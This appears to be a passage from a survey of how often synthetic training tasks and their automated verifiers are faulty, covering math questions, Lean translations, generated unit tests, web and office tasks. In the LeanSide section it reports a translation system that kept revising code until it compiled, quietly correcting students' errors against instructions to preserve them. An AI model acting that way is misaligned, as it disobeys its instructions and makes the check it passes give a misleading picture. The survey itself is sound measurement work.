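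GPT-4o, the grader in the RV-Syn comparison, was right on about 72% of MathDebugger's questions. Its scores imply the following error rates.

| MathDebugger questions | Faulty questions that GPT-4o accepted | Sound questions that GPT-4o rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Based on school problems | 44% | 11% |
| Based on competition problems | 39% | 16% |

In the RV-Syn comparison, GPT-4o reported problem errors in at most 5.6% of any set. If it had rejected sound questions at these rates, it would have reported errors in more than 10% of every set. The prompts and problems were different, and GPT-4o evidently flagged questions much less readily there. A judge that flags questions less readily usually misses more faults, so the problem error rates in the RV-Syn table may well be too low.

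Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, studied faults that arose in ordinary generation. Five models wrote 10,000 questions based on NuminaMath, and experts labelled some of them to form the ValiMath benchmark. Of its 2,147 questions, 848 (39.5%) are faulty. Contradictions are the most common fault, with 300 questions. Another 143 have faults typical of generated text, such as leftover instructions to rewrite the problem or an answer included in the question.

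The 39.5% isn't a prevalence rate either, because Shen and colleagues selected for faulty questions before the experts saw them. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to classify the generated questions, then chose about 4,000, aiming for three classified as faulty for every one classified as sound. They report that fewer than 30% of the raw questions were faulty in preliminary experiments. This is their closest figure to a natural rate, but it is only a loose upper limit for unfiltered questions.

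The selection also shows how unreliable a model's fault flags can be. If the 2,147 questions had the intended mixture, Qwen had flagged 75% of them as faulty. The experts found only 39.5% faulty, so at least 47% of Qwen's flags would have been wrong.

Labeling every ValiMath question sound would be correct 60.5% of the time. When asked for a direct verdict, GPT-4o was correct 66.6% of the time and o4-mini 73.3%. Shen and colleagues raised o4-mini's accuracy to 79.2% by dividing the check into five steps, which looked for stray instructions, language errors, conditions that are wrong in themselves, conflicts between conditions, and missing conditions.

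They also combined the verdicts of several models. Stricter voting left a smaller share of faulty questions but discarded many more sound ones.

| Rule for keeping a question | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,299 | 848 | 39.5% |
| At least one of three models accepts it | 1,130 | 311 | 21.6% |
| At least two of three models accept it | 987 | 158 | 13.8% |
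| All of five models accept it | 660 | 54 | 7.6% |

The five-model rule discarded 49% of the sound questions but still passed 54 faulty ones. Far fewer faulty questions would have passed if the five models had missed faults independently.

### Machine-translated formal statements

Some math tasks have no answer key. Instead, one model translates the problem into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and another tries to prove the resulting statement. As the verifier, Lean rejects invalid proofs very reliably, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

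If a translation of the pen problem leaves out "largest", the formal statement claims only that some number of pens is impossible to buy exactly. A proof that nobody can buy exactly one pen then earns full reward. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which dropping a minimality condition leaves a much weaker statement that Lean still accepts.

A question that asks for a number is also difficult to translate into a theorem, because a theorem has to make a claim. The translator can insert the answer, but if it inserts 18 when the correct answer is 17, the statement is false and can't be proved. Hirtz and colleagues tested translation on 300 competition problems, nearly all of which asked for an answer. A model that translated each problem in one step, without seeing a solution, inserted an answer in 70.9% of cases, according to a model judge.

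Lean's conventions cause further errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formalized open problems, lists mistakes such as overlooking that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that subtracting them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

Expert audits have found unfaithful statements in code that Lean accepts. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, four experts in mathematical optimization compared the statements from 20 papers with their sources. They found no discrepancy in 13 papers and 21 unfaithful statements in the other seven, although every project had complete proofs. Unfaithful statements appeared in 35% of the papers but made up a much smaller share of all the statements.

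*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used a model judge to compare statements from three formalization systems with their sources. The judge rated 54%, 73% and 82% of the systems' statements as faithful. Common faults were translating only part of a statement and adding assumptions absent from the source. One Lean proof covered only $n$ from 1 to 7, although the source stated the result for every $n$. The percentages depend on how strictly the judge treats partial coverage. An incomplete translation can still be a usable training task if the missing part isn't needed.

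Human-written statements provide a useful comparison. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which people then checked, found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%). The team corrected them before release, so this rate applies to the reviewed drafts. The paper also reports that Formal Conjectures had merged 511 corrections by October 2026 and contained 3,604 statements. These counts don't give a defect rate, because a statement can need several corrections and some errors may remain undiscovered.

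A faithful translation can also be unprovable if the source is wrong. In seven more of the 50 journal papers, the audits found that the theorem was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that 18 of 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost context during extraction. It also notes that a statement may have several faithful translations, so one that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, just as an answer that differs from the key doesn't prove the key wrong.

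Figures for large machine-translated training collections, such as Lean Workbook and NuminaMath-LEAN, are harder to find. Two available rates describe output before filtering, so neither shows how many unfaithful statements remain in a released dataset. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a 60.7% rejection rate from FormalMATH, whose pipeline checked the meaning of statements that Lean had already accepted as valid code. Hirtz and colleagues tested Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for translation, on the 300 competition problems. On its first attempt, 26.7% of its statements both compiled and passed a model judge's check of their meaning.

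Translating a math question into Lean can hide a contradiction that formal code should expose, because the translator may silently repair it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tutoring system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that stopped the code from compiling. The system revised the code until it compiled, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake, despite instructions to preserve it.

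## Samples of coding, research and web tasks inspected by people

A test suite can run without errors and still check for the wrong thing, just as Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement. People can find such faults by reading the prompt and the verifier together and judging whether the verifier checks the work described in the prompt. This is slow, so developers usually have people inspect 50 to 250 tasks from a dataset of thousands.

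### Contest problems with voted labels

Wu and colleagues drew 150 tasks at random from the X-Coder programming dataset for inspection. The 19 wrong reference solutions mentioned earlier come from this audit, which covered three questions about each task.

| Question | Yes | Tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task well defined? | 90.0% | 15 |
| Is the reference solution correct? | 87.3% | 19 |
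| Are the test labels correct? | 87.3% | 19 |

One task can fail on several questions, so the number of tasks with a fault is between 19 (12.7%), if the failures overlap as much as possible, and 53 (35%), if none overlap.

Two models wrote about eight candidate programs for each task, and the programs' most common output on each test input became the label. To select a reference solution, the pipeline chose the program that best matched the labels on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and used the other half to confirm the choice. The labels and the reference solution therefore depend on the same programs, and a bug those programs share can corrupt both.

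On TACO problems with trusted outputs, increasing the number of voting programs from the model DeepSeek-R1 from four to sixteen raised the share of correct labels only from 94.4% to 95.1%. Mixing models helped more in a separate experiment, where two programs from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3 gave 92.6% correct labels, compared with 89.9% for four from DeepSeek-R1 alone.

The inspectors traced 94% of the wrong labels to tasks that gave a function signature but no input or output format, and whose tests had empty expected outputs. The vote may well have been unanimous on these labels, because a program that only defines `second_largest` prints nothing when the pipeline runs it, and eight such programs would all produce the same empty output. The verifier then rewards any program that prints nothing. Function-style tasks made up about 15% of the dataset, so a typical sample of 150 would contain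 about 22. The fault affected about 18 tasks in this sample, so it may have affected most tasks of that style.

Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects tasks with this fault. Removing those 18 tasks from the sample would leave 132, of which one (0.8%) has wrong labels. That rate is calculated from the old sample, not measured, and it assumes that the 94% refers to tasks rather than individual labels and that the filter catches every case. Even under those assumptions, the Wilson interval for 1 in 132 runs from 0.1% to 4.2%. The filter also wasn't designed to catch ill-defined tasks or wrong reference solutions, though it would remove such tasks if they also had the fault it targets.

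The sample came from the tasks used for supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues reserved more strongly verified tasks for reinforcement learning, so the defect rate there could be lower. Their reward is the share of tests passed, which reduces the effect of a wrong label. If one of 20 labels is wrong, every correct program scores 0.95, and the loss largely cancels out when training compares the attempts with one another. But a program with the same bug as the voters scores 1.0, which is higher than the correct programs score.

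### What low scores from strong solvers indicate

Wu and colleagues made a second estimate with GPT-5-High, OpenAI's GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort. They first discarded about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5-High passed none of their tests. They then counted the remaining tasks on which it or another model scored very low in a single attempt.

| Model | Tasks with under 20% of tests passed | Tasks with all tests passed |
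|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.12% | 23.66% |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.06% | 23.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.57% | 28.18% |
| GPT-5-High | 3.07% | 66.98% |

Like any pass-rate filter, this estimate counts difficult tasks along with faulty ones. The share of low scores falls from 13% to 3% as the solver improves, although the number of faulty tasks stays the same. Many of these tasks are meant to be hard. A classifier with 84% accuracy rated 90% of 1,000 generated tasks 2400 or 2600 on the difficulty scale of the contest site Codeforces, a level that challenges very strong competitors.

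Faulty tasks can also produce high scores, such as when their tests are too loose, so the defect rate could be higher or lower than 3.07%. That figure also excludes the tasks that Wu and colleagues had already discarded.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the human audit. When they chose reference solutions from DeepSeek-R1's programs alone, only 23.66% of the chosen solutions passed all the voted tests. If a reference solution fails a test, either the solution or the label is wrong, unless the program ran out of time. Yet the inspectors' counts imply that at least 112 of the 150 tasks (75%) had both a correct solution and correct labels. The audited tasks may have been selected more strictly, or had better solutions because a second model contributed candidates. The inspectors may also have missed errors, since programs for problems this hard are difficult to check.

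### Research tasks graded with rubric trees

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated about 8,000 tasks for agents that search the web and write answers with citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web, organized the facts it found into a tree of requirements, and wrote a question to fit the tree. For a question about a bridge, the tree might require that the bridge opened before 1900 and is over 500 metres long, and that a source supports each claim. For "objective" tasks like this one, whose answers can be checked against evidence, GPT-5 wrote a Python program that checks each requirement and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. "Open-ended" tasks ask for a report, which a model judge compares with a reference report.

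Four computer science graduate students first examined 50 of the Python programs. Two programs didn't run properly, and six applied the requirements incorrectly. Some added requirements that the task didn't mention, which can cause false negatives. Others can cause false positives because they checked only the wording of an answer and not whether it was true, or didn't reject an answer without sources.

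A larger inspection covered 200 tasks from the final fine-tuning data. Ten people inspected the 100 objective tasks, and five inspected the 100 open-ended ones.

| Criterion | Passed | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective tasks** | | |
| Requirements are valid, relevant and free of hard-coded answers | 99% | One hard-coded requirement |
| Question is clear, solvable and matches the tree | 99% | One question left out a requirement |
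| Program applies the tree and the task correctly | 97% | The same hard-coded requirement; two programs added requirements |
| Answer in the saved trajectory is correct | 100% | None |
| **Open-ended tasks** | | |
| Task is clear and suited to a long answer with sources | 98% | Two under-specified tasks |
| Rubric is accurate, relevant, complete and free of repetition | 96% | One missing aspect, two partly redundant criteria, one unnecessary requirement |
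| Report in the saved trajectory is correct, complete and well written | 98% | One left out key criteria; one repeated paragraphs |

The table lists the hard-coded requirement twice, so the objective tasks had four separate faults. If each was in a different task, the defect rate is 4%, with a Wilson interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. The open-ended tasks had six faults in the task or rubric, though a partly redundant criterion may only overweight one quality. The two faults in saved reports matter for fine-tuning but aren't task defects.

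The way Xie and colleagues selected the data helps explain these low rates. They kept an objective task for fine-tuning only if a teacher model produced an answer that got full marks from the task's program, which excluded any task whose program rejects every answer. The inspectors didn't sample any of the 864 objective tasks for reinforcement learning, which were the ones the teacher never solved.

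A small number of impossible tasks could therefore make up a large share of the reinforcement learning set. Xie and colleagues had 5,934 objective tasks before this split. If 2% of them, or 119 tasks, had a program that could never give full marks, none would enter the fine-tuning set, but all 119 would qualify for reinforcement learning and make up 14% of that set's 864 tasks. Partial credit would reduce the harm, because an attempt could still earn reward for the requirements it can meet.

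The inspectors also compared 110 verdicts from the Python programs with their own and agreed with 108. In both disagreements, the program had accepted a wrong answer. This is more serious if few of the 110 answers were wrong. If 20 were wrong, for example, the programs accepted a tenth of them.

For open-ended tasks, the reward can be inconsistent even when the rubric is sound. Xie and colleagues scored three reports for each of 45 tasks with the original judge, the small model Qwen3-4B, and then with GPT-OSS-20B. The ranking of the reports changed on 17 tasks, mostly where their scores were close.

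### Websites where a task cannot be completed

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a web task that no agent could have completed because the site was broken. The agent had to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 from a model-generated shop. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another. The link to the cart was missing, the "Add to cart" button didn't put anything in the stored cart, and no button could mark the order as placed.

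Zhang and colleagues generated 500 such sites in fields including banking, healthcare and education. Their pipeline uses fixed rules and model judges to find faults, repairs them, and then searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task. It marks a task as feasible if the search succeeds within a set number of steps. Since the search also guides the repairs, a repaired site might pass the search and still not work properly.

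To test this, Zhang and colleagues sampled 720 tasks from 120 sites and ran a second search program they wrote separately. They also replayed 240 of the tasks themselves.

| Measure | Raw sites | Repaired sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the pipeline's search marked feasible | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Tasks that the second search marked feasible | 46.1% | 92.9% |
| Tasks that the authors could complete | 44.8% | 91.7% |
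| Tasks that the pipeline wrongly marked feasible | 12.4% | 2.3% |

A task counts in the last row only if both the second search and the authors judged it infeasible. The fall from 12.4% to 2.3% therefore measures how much less often the pipeline misjudged feasibility, not the share of tasks still broken. The authors couldn't complete 8.3% of the tasks on repaired sites, which is a better estimate of the residual defect rate if the pipeline keeps every task. If all 240 replays were on repaired sites, the Wilson interval for this rate is about 5% to 13%, and faults shared by tasks on the same site would widen it.

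The paper calls this an independent audit, but only the second search program was separate from the repair process. The people who replayed the tasks had also built the system.

Another of their experiments shows why human attempts are useful. When the pipeline made repairs using only fixed rules, the share of tasks marked feasible rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, but the human success rate fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. With all the repairs, it reached 91.4%.

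Zhang and colleagues also labelled 1,286 faults by hand on 80 raw sites, about 16 per site. The full pipeline detected 87.2% of these faults, and 91.5% of the faults it reported were real. Fixed rules alone detected only 39.4%, though 96.1% of the faults they reported were real. Rules are good at finding a broken link, for example, but they often miss a task that lacks a necessary step.

### Office, tool and computer-use tasks

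*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) manually inspected a sample of 144 synthetic tasks that its agent trained on over three rounds. Eight (5.6%) were invalid, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 11%. The main causes were ambiguous descriptions, missing information, and software that lacked a feature the task needed.

In *AgentSynth* (2025), inspectors judged 91 of 100 computer-use tasks both feasible and realistic. The other nine weren't necessarily defective, since an agent can complete an unrealistic task and a verifier can grade it correctly.

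*Agent-R²* (2026) describes synthetic office tasks, each built from a planned workflow and graded with a rubric. In 14 of 100 inspected tasks, the question only partly matched its workflow, for instance because it left out a requested document. Two rubric items had wrong numbers, which *Agent-R²* reports as 99.8% validity. That percentage implies about 1,000 items across the 100 tasks, so the errors affect 0.2% of items but could affect 2% of tasks if each is in a different task.

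Some inspections compared people's judgments of attempts with the verifier's. For *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed ten attempts from each of 16 groups of computer applications. For *ANCHOR* (2026), annotators judged 100 attempts without seeing the verifier's decision.

| Dataset | Verdicts compared | Agreement with people | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCALECUA* | 160 | 82.5% | 76–88% |
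| *ANCHOR* | 100 | 87% | 79–92% |
| *AgentSynth* | 100 | 88% | 80–93% |
| Xie and colleagues | 110 | 98.2% | 94–99.5% |

The tasks and verifiers differ too much to support a ranking. The agreement rate does not separate false positives from false negatives, and the person may have been wrong in some disagreements. *ANCHOR* describes most of its 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases.

People sometimes help to filter a dataset without measuring its defect rate. For *SearchArt* (2026), a set of synthetic search questions, people removed questions that seemed artificial, and the developers then discarded those that a model answered inconsistently. *ToolSpace* (2026) relies on a reference check for its tool-use tasks, with the original sequence of tool calls as the reference solution. Some tests examine intermediate results, so they might reject an agent that reaches the right final result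 another way, and the reference check wouldn't reveal this. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which includes synthetic office tasks, acknowledges that larger human audits are needed to measure how often its verifiers accept wrong work or reject correct work.

### How far to trust the inspectors

Few of these audits report how often two inspectors agreed. Xie and colleagues do, and give a figure above 95% on a small set of tasks that all annotators judged as training. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every task passes. If two inspectors each passed 98% of tasks at random, without reading them, they would still agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

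$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two careless inspectors would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. *AgentSynth* reports a kappa of 0.74 for judgments of the verifier's accuracy. If chance agreement was 50%, this means that the inspectors agreed 87% of the time.

Inspectors may agree least on the tasks that most need a human reader. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of synthetic search questions, some deliberately ambiguous. Annotators agreed less about whether the answers to the ambiguous questions were correct. Under-specified training tasks probably cause the same difficulty, because two inspectors can disagree about what a prompt leaves open.

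Small samples are better at revealing common faults than at measuring rare ones. The empty labels in X-Coder affected about one task in eight, so almost any sample of 150 would have exposed them. A fault that affects 1% of tasks is absent from 37% of random samples of 100. Larger samples are slow to inspect. An objective task in *QUEST* can have more than 100 requirements and over 2,000 lines of grading code, and inspecting such a task took more than an hour.

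The developers of the data organized all the inspections described here, and developers choose which tasks to sample and what counts as a fault. The results still have value, and Wu and colleagues published unfavorable error rates for their own dataset. Xie and colleagues have released their data, so an outside team could inspect the 864 objective tasks used for reinforcement learning. At an hour or more per task, a sample of 100 would take at least 100 hours.

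## Generated unit tests compared with trusted tests and programs

People can inspect a few hundred tasks, but a computer can run many thousands of programs against a test suite. If an auditor already knows which programs are correct, for instance because a contest site has judged them, the auditor can count how many the model-written tests misclassify. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct programs that fail.

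Suppose a prompt asks for a function `sort_numbers(numbers)` that returns the numbers in a list in ascending order. A model writes tests with the lists [3, 1, 2], [9, 7, 8] and [5, 4], none of which contains duplicates. It also tests that the function leaves the original list unchanged, which the prompt doesn't require. The auditor then runs ten programs.

| Programs | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
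| 5 correct | 4 | 1 |
| 5 wrong | 2 | 3 |

The two wrong programs that pass use `sorted(set(numbers))`, which removes duplicates, turning [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The correct program that fails rearranges the original list before returning it. The false-positive rate is 2 in 5 (40%), and the false-negative rate is 1 in 5 (20%). A test with [2, 1, 2] would lower the false-positive rate to zero.

Of the six programs that pass, two are wrong, which is 33%. Papers sometimes call this share of rewarded attempts a false-positive rate too.

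### How KodCode and AceCode filter their tests

*KODCODE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 447,000 programming tasks in which models wrote the questions, the reference solutions and the tests. Many questions started from human material, such as contest problems or library documentation. GPT-4o wrote a solution and tests for each question, and the pipeline kept them if the solution passed and the tests ran every branch of its code. Otherwise, GPT-4o could rewrite both the solution and the tests, for up to ten attempts in all.

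Neither condition requires demanding tests. The solution `return sorted(numbers)` has no branches, so a single test with [3, 1, 2] covers all of it. The retries also create up to ten chances for a wrong solution to pass equally wrong tests.

This procedure produced 279,000 tasks. A model then rewrote many of the questions in another format to make 168,000 more tasks. These kept the original solutions and tests, so one faulty test suite can appear in two tasks.

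Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the AceCode dataset in *ACECODER* by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite questions from existing datasets and "imagine" about 20 tests for each. They had no trusted solutions, so they had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write one program per question and deleted every test that the program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 89,422 of the 124,006 questions, with about 1.39 million tests. As in KodCode, both the questions and the tests are synthetic.

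AceCode's filter can make a test suite worse by deleting correct tests that Qwen's program fails. For example, if Qwen's program were `sorted(set(numbers))`, it would wrongly remove duplicates and fail a correct test with the input [2, 1, 2]. If that were the only test that exposed the bug, deleting it would let other programs with the same bug earn full reward.

### KodCode's check against human-written tests

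Xu and colleagues checked their procedure on 90 questions from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with human-written tests. GPT-4o's solutions to 80 questions passed its own tests, and 78 of those also passed the human-written ones. They report an error rate below 2.5%, though 2 in 80 is exactly 2.5%, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 8.7%. The two failures exclude some that Xu and colleagues excused after manual review because an ambiguous question had led to a different input format or numerical precision.

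MBPP resembles the easiest part of KodCode. In KodCode's simplest group, 4% of questions failed all ten attempts, compared with 51% of those modelled on problems from the contest site Codeforces. GPT-4o is more likely to make mistakes on hard questions, so there are more chances for the same mistake to appear in both its solution and its tests.

A second check used 381 questions from LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. 190 solutions passed GPT-4o's own tests, and 189 of those also passed the trusted tests. This is good evidence that the filter keeps mostly correct solutions even for harder questions. However, it discarded half of the questions, probably including many of the hardest.

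Both checks measure errors in the reference solutions. They don't show whether KodCode's tests would reject a wrong program, which matters more for reinforcement learning. A task with the reference solution `sorted(numbers)` and no test for duplicates would pass either check, even though its tests could accept a program that wrongly removes duplicates.

### Contest problems with official verdicts

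He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how well tests separate correct programs from wrong ones in *HARDTESTS*. Their dataset, HardTests, has 47,136 human-written contest problems, with generated tests for about 32,500 of them. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote some small inputs directly. It also wrote programs to generate random inputs and inputs designed to break particular wrong approaches. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs, which avoids the bugs shared by model-written solutions that can corrupt X-Coder's voted labels.

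| Dataset | Who wrote the problems | Source of generated test inputs | Source of expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode | Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| AceCode | GPT-4o-mini, from existing questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| TACO | People | GPT-4o, alongside older tests | Existing correct programs |
| HardTests | People | GPT-4o and programs it wrote | Human-written programs |

He and colleagues compared HardTests with TACO on 653 problems from the contest site AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the Codeforces comparison also included human submissions. The researchers used official tests or the contest site's own verdicts to establish which programs were correct. To make the comparison fair, they removed official tests that TACO includes for some problems, so the TACO dataset as released may be somewhat better than these figures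 indicate.

They report that TACO's false-positive rate exceeds 90% on difficult problems. This appears to be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because that share is 90.2% in their results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the hardest Codeforces problems. The rate is much lower for programs from stronger models.

| Hardest problems, by author of the programs | Wrong share of programs accepted by TACO | Wrong share of programs accepted by HardTests |
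|---|---|---|
| **AtCoder** | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 15.8% |
| **Codeforces** | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 90.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 20.2% |
| People | 37.8% | 35.8% |

A weak model writes few correct programs for hard problems, so even a small share of its wrong programs can outnumber the correct ones. The arithmetic is the same as for the residual defect rate, with wrong programs in place of faulty drafts.

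Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, the tests also accept 50 wrong programs, so 9% of the accepted programs are wrong. If only 10 are correct, the tests accept 99 wrong programs, so 91% of the accepted programs are wrong. Training a weak model on hard problems would be something like the second case, so 90% is a realistic figure for the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, but it doesn't mean that TACO's tests accept 90% of wrong programs.

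The Codeforces percentages may also be too high. He and colleagues had to submit programs to the site by hand, so they sampled half of the programs for which the test suites gave different results but only 5% of those for which all the suites gave the same result. Mistakes are more likely when the results differ, so they overstated the error rates unless they corrected for this sampling. The AtCoder comparison didn't have this problem, because they could run the official tests themselves.

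HardTests also rejected fewer correct programs. On AtCoder, averaged over the difficulty levels, TACO rejected 27% to 29% of the models' correct programs and HardTests rejected 2% to 5%. One cause is that TACO compares outputs as text. For example, one AtCoder problem involves dividing two numbers and allows an error of up to 0.001, but TACO rejected a correct program for printing a different number of decimal places from the stored answer. HardTests has a model write a special comparison function for such problems, which make up about a quarter of the dataset.

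HardTests did worse than TACO on at least one measure. Averaged over the difficulty levels, 20.9% of the human Codeforces submissions that HardTests accepted were wrong, compared with 18.5% for TACO.

He and colleagues also tried AceCode's method on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs for each. The resulting tests had a false-positive rate of 32.5% and a false-negative rate of 2.6%. A version of their own method that doesn't need a trusted solution had rates of 17.7% and 2.2%. In that version, a model writes a slow but simple solution that tries every possibility, and that solution's outputs become the labels for small inputs. These results don't measure AceCode's own defect rate, because the problems were human-written and a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the tests.

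### Wrong answers and slow programs

He and colleagues count a program as wrong if it exceeds the contest's time limit, even if its answers are always right. Slowness accounted for 30.0% of the models' failed programs but only 14.9% of the human-written ones. They also cite an earlier finding that 46% of the programs that passed the tests in CodeContests, another collection of contest problems, were correct but too slow. Even when the false-positive rate is high, most of the false positives can therefore be programs with the right logic.

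One AtCoder problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks how many steps a person can take to the right without going up. A model's program counted the steps from every square. Random heights soon go up, so each count ends after a step or two and the program finishes quickly. If the heights always fall, it needs about 5 billion comparisons. The program passed TACO's small tests and large random tests, but a test with steadily falling heights showed that it was too slow.

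Larger inputs made the biggest difference in He and colleagues' comparison. When the tests used only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 89.6% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed on the hardest AtCoder problems were wrong. Adding random inputs reduced this to 41.9%, and adding the inputs designed to break wrong approaches reduced it to 40.0%.

Model-written tests also catch slow programs less often than incorrect ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark of test writing, GPT-4.1's tests caught 42.0% of faults that caused wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that caused programs to exceed the time limit.

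Whether a slow program is a false positive depends on the prompt. The `sort_numbers` prompt sets no limit on time or input size, so a slow sorting program is a correct answer. A contest problem states both limits, so a verifier makes an error if it accepts a program that is too slow. An audit that counts incorrect and slow programs together can't show whether training would teach a model wrong logic or merely inefficient code.

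### More tests and better tests

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured the share of wrong programs that a test suite detects. It used human-written problems from TACO, and models of various sizes produced the wrong programs by imitating programmers of different skill levels. TACO's original tests detected 89.3% of these programs, a false-positive rate of 10.7%. This is compatible with He and colleagues' 90% because the two rates have different denominators. *Themis* also covered a wider range of difficulty and kept TACO's original tests.

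In the paper's own pipeline, a model writes one program that generates inputs and another that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. Existing correct solutions produce the expected outputs. These tests detected 95.6% of the wrong programs when DeepSeek-R1 was the model, and 88.5%, slightly less than the original tests, when it was the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Nearly 40% of the TACO problems had five tests or fewer, while the new suites averaged about 107. But Ye and colleagues could reduce a suite to about 20 tests and still detect 94.7% of the wrong programs. They chose tests that exposed wrong programs made in the same way as those in the evaluation, so the reduced suites might miss more mistakes of other kinds. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the tests reject correct programs.

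Ye and colleagues also suspected that KodCode's tests were too lenient. When they trained a model on 10,000 random KodCode tasks, its average reward quickly approached 1, which they attributed to false positives. But easy tasks would have the same effect, and their follow-up removed both easy tasks and tasks with few tests, so the result doesn't establish a false-positive rate for KodCode.

### Correct programs that generated tests reject

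In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite error. In their pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. They selected 200 Python solutions that had passed the tests and 100 that had failed, and asked programmers to review the tests and write better ones.

The reviewers considered 21% of the test suites both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, like the sorting tests without duplicates. Of the solutions that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior programmers. This suggests that the pipeline discarded many usable solutions, although 49% isn't the false-negative rate, whose denominator is all correct programs.

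The generated tests and the expert-reviewed tests agreed barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.07). If this kappa and the 49% describe the same verdicts, only about 57% of the solutions that passed the generated tests also passed the expert-reviewed tests. The expert-reviewed tests may have been too strict in places, since Gureja and colleagues asked for tests of error handling, which a prompt might not mention.

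The generated MBPP tests in Zhang's study may also have rejected some correct programs, since Zhang verified bugs in fewer than half of the attempts that failed only those tests.

Adding tests can make false negatives more common when the verifier requires a program to pass every test, because one wrong test is then enough to reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a suite of 8 has a 22% chance of containing at least one wrong test, and a suite of 20 has a 46% chance. Gureja and colleagues found that requiring solutions to pass more tests removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems.

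Fine-tuning gave better results when solutions had to pass only 60% to 80% of the tests instead of all of them, though with the simplest tests a lower threshold made the results worse. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, where a lower threshold could reward more wrong programs. For example, if only one of ten sorting tests contains duplicates, `sorted(set(numbers))`, which removes duplicates, fails that test but passes the other nine, so a threshold of 80% would accept it.

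## Repository tasks re-run with reference fixes, empty attempts and alternative patches

Auditors can use verdicts from contest sites to learn which of many thousands of programs are correct. No such verdicts exist for repository tasks, in which an agent changes the code of an existing software project. Each task usually comes with a single reference fix, so to find out whether other changes pass the tests, an auditor has to write patches (sets of edits to the code) or collect them from models.

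Suppose an online shop's code has a function `parse_price(text)` that turns text into a number. The issue, which is the prompt in a repository task, reports that `parse_price("1,200")` returns 1. It requests support for prices with commas and an error when the text is empty. The hidden tests check that "1,200" gives 1200 and that the error message reads "empty price".

| Patch | Correct? | Tests |
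|---|---|---|
| None | No | Fail |
| Reference fix: removes every comma, message "empty price" | Yes | Pass |
| Removes every comma, message "no price given" | Yes | Fail |
| Removes only the first comma, message "empty price" | No | Pass |

The tests for this task reject a correct patch because they require wording that the issue doesn't give, and they accept a patch that still misreads "1,200,000". The empty-attempt check and the reference check would miss both defects.

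### Which parts a model wrote

Repository datasets combine human and model-written parts in different ways.

| Dataset | Source of the code change | Parts that a model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | A bug planted in a working project; the reference fix reverses it | The issue |
| R2E-Gym | Real code changes | The issue |
| Scale-SWE | Real projects | The container recipe and the test harness |
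| SWE-rebench V2 | Real pull requests (changes that a project accepted) | The installation scripts and the programs that read test output |
| SWE-Gym | Real pull requests | None |

*SWE-smith* (2025) acknowledges that its pipeline has no check for under-specified issues or for issues that give away the solution.

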